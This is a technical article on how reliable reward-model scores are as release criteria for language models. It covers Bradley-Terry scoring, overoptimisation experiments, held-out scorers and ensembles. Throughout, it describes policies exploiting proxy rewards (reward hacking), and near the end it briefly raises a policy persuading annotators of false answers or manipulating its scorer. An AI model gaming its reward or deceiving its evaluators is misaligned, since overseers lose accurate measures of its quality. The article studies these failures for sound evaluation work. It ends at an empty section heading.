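# Reliability of reward-model scores as release criteria for language models

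## What a reward-model score measures and what a release gate needs

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's reply and gives the reply a single numerical score. Developers use judgements by people or other AI systems about which of two replies is better to train it to give the preferred reply a higher score. They then use its scores in place of new judgements to train language models, choose among several replies, and compare fine-tuned models by their average scores over a set of prompts, as Meta did with Llama 2.

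A developer can then easily use the score in a release gate, a rule stated in advance that a candidate model must satisfy before deployment. The score is quick and inexpensive to compute, and a threshold on it is easy to write down. How reliable such a threshold is depends on what the score measures, which in turn depends on how the reward model is trained.

### From preferences to a number

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference data and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model.

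Each preference example consists of a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. Usually an annotator picks the better of two replies, though Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, also describe graded answers and rankings of four or more replies. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the reward model receives only their final choice.

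To turn verdicts into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item in a contest a positive strength p, and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring reply's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3.

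The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs r. For each trio in the data, training computes a loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the two replies score the same, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 when the chosen reply trails by 2. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over all trios. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

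The formula also depends on assumptions about annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists them: every reply has one fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution would give a different formula, and different scores from the same data. The formula has no separate parameter for the spread of the annotators' biases, so it measures reward relative to how much they disagree. If the annotators had agreed with each other more, the same difference in quality would have produced a larger gap in scores.

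### What training leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. If one reply scores 2.0 and the other 1.5, the loss is the same as if they scored −40.0 and −40.5. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows that the reward model fits the data equally well after adding any quantity C(x) that depends only on the prompt x. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for a poem therefore do not show that the answer is better than the poem.

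Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to pool several reward models by taking the median or the lowest of their scores, but such statistics are meaningless if each model's scores include different arbitrary constants. They therefore added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Without such a convention, score scales vary between models. Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 reward models in RewardBench and found score distributions of quite different shapes, few of them centred on zero. A rule such as "mean reward above 0" would be hard to meet with one of these models and trivial with another.

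Some developers shift all scores so that human-written replies average zero. This fixes one constant for the whole prompt set but not the separate constant for each prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that annotators should also compare replies to different prompts, which would put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. Annotators usually compare only replies to the same prompt.

The spacing of scores also varies between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) tested a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and plotted the scores of 100 replies to each of 10 random prompts against the replies' ranks. On most of the prompts, the scores departed clearly from the ranks, and by an amount that differed between prompts. Half a point can therefore move a reply above many others on one prompt and above few on another. Ten prompts are a small sample, but nothing in the loss gives reason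 to expect a different result.

A single reply's score can't be read as the probability that the reply is good. Lambert's textbook loosely describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is "of high quality", but the invariance derived in the same chapter rules out that reading for a single reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a lone score has no probabilistic meaning, and that uses such as safety gating need a calibration layer, fitted on labelled data, to convert scores into probabilities. *WildReward* (2026) does this for pairs of replies, using reward models trained on users' reactions in real conversations by a method other than the pairwise loss. It fits two extra parameters on half of a benchmark to map score gaps to probabilities, and tests the mapping on the other half. Larger gaps went with more accurate choices. A developer can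 therefore give score gaps some probabilistic meaning, but this requires labels for the kind of replies the gate will meet, and a newly trained policy may write replies unlike those already labelled.

### Half a point of reward, worked through

Suppose the candidate's reply to one prompt scores 0.5 higher than the current model's. By the formula, annotators should prefer it with probability sigmoid(0.5), or 62%. We can also express this preference in Elo, a chess rating system in which 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. A gap of 0.5 means odds of e^0.5, about 1.65 to one, and 400 × log10(1.65) is about 87 Elo points.

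Now suppose that 0.5 is the average gap over ten prompts. Converting this average in the same way can give a badly wrong result. The three invented candidates below all score 0.5 higher than the current model on average.

| Candidate | Gap on nine prompts | Gap on the tenth | Average gap | Implied win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 62% | +87 |
| B | 0 | +5 | +0.5 | 55% | +34 |
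| C | −0.5 | +9.5 | +0.5 | 44% | −42 |

Candidate C has the same average score as the others but loses most of its comparisons because the sigmoid flattens at large score gaps. Once a reply is almost certain to win, a higher score raises the average but barely changes the chance of winning.

Each gap has to be converted into a probability before the mean is taken. Even then, the result assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines the win rate as the chance that one reply is preferred to the other, averaged over prompts and sampled replies, and notes that this quantity does not depend on the formula. With enough real comparisons, one can estimate the win rate without a reward model.

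"Win rate" can also mean two different things. One of the measures Eisenstein and colleagues use counts a win whenever the new policy's reply has the higher reward. By that measure, candidate A wins on all ten prompts, a win rate of 100%. For the same replies, the gap is 0.5, from which the formula predicts a win rate of 62% among human raters. Anyone who sets a release gate as a percentage therefore has to specify which win rate they mean.

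### Other measures, and the methods they accompany

Reward-model scores belong to a family of preference metrics, which all rest on which reply someone prefers or on whether someone approves.

- The win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model's reply is preferred to another's. People, a reward model or a judge model can supply the verdicts.
- A judge model is a language model prompted to pick the better of two replies or to grade one. Because the order of presentation can sway it, Eisenstein and colleagues ran theirs on both orders, drew eight verdicts for each, and took the majority.
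- An arena rating places whole models on one scale from the votes of many users, each of whom compares two models' replies.
- The thumbs-up rate is the share of rated replies in a live product that users approve of.

Arena ratings often use the Bradley-Terry formula as well, but they compare models instead of replies. Sun and colleagues stress how different the two uses are. The arena data they cite held 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, whereas the typical reply in a reward model's training data appears in only one comparison. An arena rating therefore rests on much more data, but it describes a whole model rather than a single reply. Like a reward-model score, it has an arbitrary zero. The thumbs-up rate has fixed end points, but it reflects only the users who press a button.

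The training methods need only a line each:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy step by step to raise its reward.
- DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.
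- Best-of-n leaves the policy alone, draws n replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.
- KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from its starting point; PPO training usually subtracts a penalty for it from the reward.

PPO, DPO and best-of-n all optimise for a measure of preference. With enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

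### Three kinds of gate

An absolute floor requires the candidate to meet a fixed standard regardless of how other models perform, such as an average reward of at least 2 or at most one unsafe reply in 10,000. A floor on average reward means almost nothing when the score comes from an ordinary reward model. The constant added to all scores for a given prompt is arbitrary, so a different mix of prompts changes the average even if the policy stays the same.

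Some training methods give the score a meaningful zero. Eisenstein and colleagues note that scorers trained on labels for single replies, such as toxic or not toxic, do not have the free constant. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) keeps the comparisons but adds an outside option that lets the annotator reject every reply. The score is then the log-odds of choosing a reply over rejecting them all, and a positive score means the reply is acceptable for that prompt.

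Even so, their experiment shows how a fixed floor can fail when a system picks the best of many replies. In a small simulation, a 270-million-parameter model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier stood in for the annotators. As best-of-n went from 1 reply to 32, the average true score improved, but false acceptances (unacceptable replies that scored above zero) rose from 104 to 210. Drawing more replies raises the chance that a bad one gets a high score by luck. Rho and Lee reduced the count to 63 by drawing replies in two batches of 16 and requiring a higher score as the number drawn grew, with slightly lower average quality (0.466 against 0.486). Their result concerns single replies, but a developer who scores 32 versions of a model and puts the best one forward is selecting in the same way, so a floor that was right for one version is probably too low for the best of 32.

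A no-regression gate requires the candidate to be no worse than the model now in service, or worse by no more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The score is more reliable for this purpose because each prompt's constant cancels when the same reward model scores both models' answers to the same prompts. However, a candidate can pass with the same faults as the current model, and tolerated losses can add up over successive releases. Suppose each release may win as few as 48% of comparisons with its predecessor. After ten releases that each passed at that limit, the newest model would win 31% of comparisons with the original, if the Bradley-Terry formula holds across the whole sequence.

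Under a required-gain gate, the candidate must beat the current model by a set amount. The constants cancel here as well, but the unit now matters. A gain of 0.2 on one reward model may not equal a gain of 0.2 on another, or on the same one after retraining, so a threshold in reward points must be set again whenever the reward model changes. A threshold in human win rate is easier to reuse, as long as the raters and prompts stay comparable. With either threshold, the developer needs enough comparisons to tell the gain from noise.

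Any gate can make two kinds of error. It can pass a model that does not meet its standard (a false pass) or hold back one that does (a false block). For a given score, a stricter threshold reduces false passes but increases false blocks, and only a better measurement reduces both. The two errors are seldom equally serious. A false block on a helpfulness gate delays an improvement by some weeks, while a false pass on a safety gate exposes users to harm.

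### Choosing the better model and certifying a safe one

Choosing among replies to one prompt is the least demanding use of a score. Sun and colleagues argue that the score only needs to put the replies in the right order. Any transformation of the true reward that preserves this order selects the same reply, even if its zero point, unit and spacing are all wrong.

Choosing between two models by average reward also requires equal score gaps on different prompts to represent roughly equal differences in quality. Otherwise one inflated gap can outweigh nine accurate ones, as it did for candidate C. The comparison still doesn't need a meaningful zero point, and errors that affect both models equally cancel out. For example, if a reward model overrates long replies, the comparison holds when both models write at the same length. A wrong choice between two acceptable models also does limited harm,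 because the developer loses only the difference in quality between them.

Comparing candidates does not certify that either is safe. If one candidate complies with 2% of dangerous requests and another with 1%, a perfect comparison picks the second but does not show whether 1% is tolerable. Deciding that requires a standard from outside the comparison and a measured rate to compare with it. Faults in the reward model that affect both candidates equally cancel in a comparison, but not when each candidate is judged against a fixed standard. A reward model that overrates smooth but harmful answers will pass both candidates.

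Average scores are a poor release criterion because safety failures tend to be rare and severe. If a new model's replies become much worse on one prompt in a hundred, with a score gap of −5 on each, the average falls by 0.05. A gain of 0.051 on each of the other ninety-nine is enough to hide that drop, and a slightly friendlier tone might produce it. Because the annotators gave a single verdict that didn't separate safety from tone, improvements in tone can offset safety failures even more easily.

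Comparing a candidate with the current model can partly certify the candidate in one situation, when the current model has a long and acceptable record in use. The developer can then test both on safety prompts alone and require that the candidate do no worse. The current model's record sets the standard, so the score only has to detect a decline. But it must detect declines in the replies where a failure would matter, and there is no assurance that an overall preference score will do so.

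## How scores separate from quality under optimisation

A reward model can predict annotators' choices well on ordinary replies and still mislead a developer who selects or trains for high scores. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is the proxy reward, the score a developer can compute and optimise. The quality it stands for is the gold reward, which in practice nobody can observe directly.

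### Why a selected reply looks better than it is

Suppose a reply's quality is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the reward model adds an error of +1 or −1, also with equal chance and unrelated to the quality. Over all replies the errors average zero, so the average score is a fair estimate of the average quality. But selecting replies with high scores favours positive errors as well as good replies. The replies that score +2, for example, all have a quality of +1 and an error of +1, so their scores overstate their quality by one point.

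Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a formula for the more realistic case in which quality X and error Z are independent and both follow normal distributions. If both average zero,

expected quality of a reply with score s = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When errors vary as much as quality does, the expected quality is half the score. The table applies this to best-of-n, with a standard deviation of 1 for both quality and error.

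| Replies drawn | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The score overstates quality by a growing amount, but a developer who knew the variances of quality and error could correct for this by halving every score. Quality also keeps rising, so errors of this kind can't produce the fall in quality that marks overoptimisation. That fall requires errors that either have a differently shaped distribution or depend on quality.

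### When very large errors are common

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of selecting replies for high scores depends on how quickly errors in the score become rarer as they get larger. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extreme score almost always comes from a huge error on a mediocre reply. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected replies therefore falls back to the average of all replies.

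The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is more accurate, but it too fails when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that one reply in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that writes such replies 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 5. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.07 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). If the policy instead writes replies scoring above a million 0.0005% of the time, it achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.00014 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the divergence is about 5 nats in both cases.

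Under heavy tails, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from its starting point, leaving nearly all its replies unchanged. Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a normal distribution. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that wrote the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge from its starting point by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it does not exclude an exploit that gains more reward for the same divergence, but they found no sign of one in these models.

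Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and only replies with quality between −1 and 1 receive an error, which has a variance of 4. Although the error averages zero at every level of quality, about one reply in 190 falls in this range and has an error that lifts its score above 5, while only one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. The average quality of the selected replies stays below 1 however high the threshold is set. It could rise without limit if the light-tailed errors were independent of quality.

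### A reward model in place of the human

Measuring the effect with people would take very many labels, because the differences are small and a curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, in place of human labellers and defined its scores as the gold reward. A language model wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts, and the reply with the higher gold score counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 were used as a test set.

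They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, then plotted both rewards against the distance the policy had moved. The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

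With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the gold reward:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(a − b d);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger a makes the climb steeper, and a larger b makes the curve turn earlier. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). At twice that distance the policy is no better than at the start. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b times that distance. The gain reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, a more gradual decline than for best-of-n. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there.

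For best-of-n the KL divergence follows from the number of replies:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.8 nats for 16 replies, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Eisenstein and colleagues cite a later result that treats it as an upper bound. With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which a developer reaches by drawing about 148 replies. The gold reward is 1 at that point and falls to 0.66 at 60,000 replies, even though the winning reply's proxy score keeps rising.

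Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 replies before they ran the experiment with 60,000, so the formula predicted the later results well rather than being fitted to them. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall under PPO with different models, a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

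### What moves the peak

Larger reward models helped. For best-of-n, the coefficients *a* and *b* changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed and *b* fell as the reward model grew, so the peak came later and was higher.

More preference data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same dataset left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

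Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation than their 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly equal. They compared only these two sizes, so the result can't support a forecast for today's much larger policies.

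The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller distance from the initial policy, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. At any given distance, the penalised policy had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

KL divergence was also a poor scale for comparing optimisation methods. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the gold or proxy reward. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL divergence found to be safe for best-of-n is also safe for PPO. The methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although PPO peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward.

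Gao and colleagues explain the two constants with a taxonomy of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). Selection on ordinary noise, as in the table above, makes the gold reward climb more slowly than the proxy, and they think a reflects this effect. They attribute b mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which the proxy is no longer related to quality. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This fits Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation for the decline, which is that the features that earn undeserved reward also make the reply worse, so error and quality are not independent.

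### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, but the policy still implies a reward for each reply, proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since training began. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this implicit reward also separates from quality as it is optimised.

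Rafailov et al. (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions, and ran each method at seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy close to the starting model. GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and the policy's win rate served as the measure of quality in place of a gold reward.

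The win rate again rose and then fell as distance increased. Under weak constraints, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well as their formula. The experiment therefore confirms the rise and fall but doesn't establish which formula describes it. With 256 test prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the evidence is the pattern across many runs.

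Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that many different policies can minimise the loss. Suppose the starting policy gives replies A, B and C equal probability, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely. A policy that writes only A and B, in equal shares, therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that writes C, which nobody has rated, 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible replies and likewise allow many policies to minimise the loss.

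Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relation between the win rate and the implicit reward's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the preferred reply higher. A developer therefore can't detect the problem by checking that accuracy. For DPO and similar methods, the training statistics are no better as a release criterion than a reward model's score.

### How much quality the preference data can buy

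Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for a simplified setting. They imagine a large stock of possible replies, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given reply suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The average improvement over the starting policy then obeys

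gain ≤ σ × sqrt(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

One half of the proof bounds the gain in terms of K. The starting policy picks replies without regard to their gold reward, so their rewards follow the normal distribution. A policy can raise its average only by shifting probability towards better replies, and each shift adds to its KL divergence. A standard inequality gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = sqrt(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ × sqrt(2K).

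The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt at hand. The developer knows nothing about any other reply, so its expected reward is the average. Even someone who knew the exact rewards of the compared replies could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of N normal draws is expected to exceed the average by at most σ × sqrt(2 log N). The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a reply with average expected reward instead. The gain cannot exceed either limit, so the smaller one applies.

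Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. If the developer uses all M comparisons to rank about sqrt(2M) replies completely and then picks the highest-ranked suitable one, the gain grows in the same way, with log(p × sqrt(M)) in place of log(pM) when the budgets are large.

Suppose p is 0.001 and K is large enough not to matter. With 300,000 comparisons, 2pM is 600 and the bound is sqrt(2 × log 601), or about 3.6 standard deviations. Using 600,000 comparisons raises the bound to about 3.8, and doubling it would take about 65 trillion. With the original 300,000, increasing the KL divergence beyond 6.4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 1,600 replies, does not raise the bound. Further optimisation can raise only the proxy reward. The bound levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the data, and a policy trained on an imperfect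 proxy may do much worse.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, varying M from 600 to 300,000. They drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, varied n in best-of-n, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in sqrt(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for sqrt(M) and 57% for M.

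The experiment establishes diminishing returns more firmly than it does the exact law. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, sqrt(log M) and log M are statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels log M fits very slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, sqrt(log M) fits better. The slope and intercept are fitted separately for each curve, so the fits test the shape of the curve but not the height of the bound. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, which mixes the benefit of more labels with that of more varied prompts. They also found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer deciding when to stop does not have.

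### Gating on the reward model used in training

Suppose two candidates are optimised against the same reward model and follow the invented best-of-n curve above, with a = 1 and b = 0.25. Candidate A stops at d = 2 and candidate B at d = 3. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so B's training reward would be about 50% higher than A's. Its gold reward would be lower, at 0.75 against 1.00. If A is the model in service, B would pass a no-regression gate and probably a required-gain gate too, although users would get a worse model.

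Raising the score threshold makes the problem worse, because a candidate can meet it through further optimisation. The failure is also hard to detect during training, because the training reward looks the same before and after quality peaks. A cap on KL divergence would help if the developer knew where the peak was, but its location depends on the method, the size of the reward model and the data, and finding it requires a separate measurement of quality. A training reward that stops rising can reveal a broken training run, but the training reward should carry no weight as evidence that a candidate is good enough to release.

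Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons of the current policy's replies makes the gold reward peak at a greater distance. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the gold reward, or about 1.4 × b × d for four rounds. Retraining reduces only the part of the problem that b captures, so selecting on noise still inflates the reward model's scores. They did not test the calculation experimentally.

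### A held-out scorer

An obvious remedy is to score candidates with a reward model that was not used to train them. Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, split their preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Meta also trained a second reward model for Llama 2.

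Eisenstein and colleagues found that the second model's independence makes a large difference. They pretrained five copies of a T5 language model, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The smallest ones averaged 65.8% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

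The scores of the 25 reward models diverged under optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select the best of n replies, then scored that reply with the others. The model used for selection gave it the highest score. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy scored it lower, and models from a different copy scored it much lower still. The gap persisted with larger reward models. Two models from different pretrained copies ranked different replies first out of 16 more than half the time, and reinforcement learning against one model reduced their agreement further.

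A held-out reward model built on the same pretrained network shares some of the errors that the policy has learned to exploit, so it will still score the policy too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues think that the gap Bai and colleagues measured understates the problem for this reason. A reward model used to decide on release should have a different pretrained base and different preference data. Ideally, its labels should also come from different annotators, because two models trained on the same people's judgements can learn the same mistaken preferences.

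Developers must also avoid using the scorer in any earlier decision. Each time they use it to choose a checkpoint, tune a setting or pick the best of several noisy candidates, they favour candidates that it overrates by chance, and it starts to become another proxy. With these precautions, a held-out model is a much better measure of quality than the training reward, particularly for detecting that a candidate has passed its peak. A fall in the held-out score while the training reward rises is strong grounds for blocking a release, but a rise in both is weaker evidence in favour of release because the two models may share an error.

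### Ensembles

Combining several reward models can also make a proxy harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose five models give one reply scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another 1.5. The mean ranks the first reply higher, 2 to 1.5. The lowest score ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 1, as does the mean minus half the variance, 1.5 to 0, so one model's mistakenly high score does not decide the outcome under either rule.

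Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, neither cautious rule for combining the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation, while the plain mean did so under noisy labels. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with exact labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to stop the gold reward from declining. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which clearly reduced quality.

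Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with preference data from human annotators. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and ensembles of separately pretrained models did best, but some faults remained because every member shared them. Summarisers became too brief when trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when trained for general quality, and assistants gave formulaic answers. The two studies are compatible because an ensemble removes errors on which its members disagree, and members probably share fewer errors when the preferences come from a simulated annotator, which is a network much like the proxies, than when they come from people.

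Compute is a smaller obstacle to ensembling than it was. *Scalable Ensembling* obtained about the same gold reward from one network with three scoring heads as from three full models. Other designs route each reply to specialised parts of a larger network, but *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model of this kind, notes that routing generally makes scoring slower.

For a release gate, the most useful output of an ensemble of reward models is the disagreement among its members. If they disagree more about a candidate's replies than they did about the current model's, their scores for those replies are unreliable, and the developer can send the replies to human raters. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable, since all the members may be wrong in the same way. If the members were also used in training, the candidate has been optimised against them, however cautiously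 the developer combined their scores.

### What a simulated human cannot show

Gao and colleagues give an example using the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They show the reply that the proxy model scores highest as the number of replies increases. With 10 replies, the winner is "A sponge", which scores 0.48 on the gold model, the experiment's measure of quality. With 100, overoptimisation appears, and the winner is a confused sentence about tornadoes with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. But with 30,000, the winner calls a pothole a weakness that lets water through, and its gold score is 0.55, so it ranks as a better answer than "A sponge" by that measure.

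The experiments by Gao and colleagues measure how far the proxy departs from the labels, and assume the labels reflect what people want. Human annotators can misjudge an answer, or prefer one that only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues name this as another source of overoptimisation, which their experiments leave out. If a policy learned to persuade annotators of false answers, proxy and gold reward would rise together, so the curves would show no decline.

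The simulated annotator is also a neural network, trained in much the same way as the proxies. If they share errors, optimisation can exploit those errors without lowering the gold reward, and the measured gap will be too small. Flipping a fixed share of labels also doesn't fully imitate human disagreement, since real annotators probably disagree most on particular kinds of question. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to do. Their optimisation only chose among, or reweighted, replies that a fixed model had already written.

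None of these experiments includes a policy that deliberately manipulates its scorer. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak for that and warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable ones. The curves also plot averages over many prompts, so they cannot show whether the rare and severe failures that matter for safety begin before or after the average peaks. Developers can expect from these results that training reward and quality will diverge, but finding where this happens for a particular candidate requires human evaluation or outcomes that do not depend on a reward model.

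## Whether better reward models produce better language models

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the better reply higher. If accuracy predicted how good the resulting language model would be, a quick benchmark could replace many costly training runs. Four groups have tested whether it does by using several reward models to train language models or select their replies, then comparing the results.

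*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes on the trained models' replies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used another reward model in place of human raters, and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judge models that explain their verdicts. The last column gives the correlation between accuracy and outcome, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

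| Study | Reward models | Method | Outcome measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Average on seven tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Average on nine tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three weakest |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO, a cheaper relative of PPO | Simulated gold reward | −0.28 |
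| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Average on eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The two PPO figures in the second row can be calculated from the scores that Malik and colleagues list for each reward model. Lai and colleagues do not state how many reward models they correlated, but seven is consistent with all three of their published values.

### Choosing among replies

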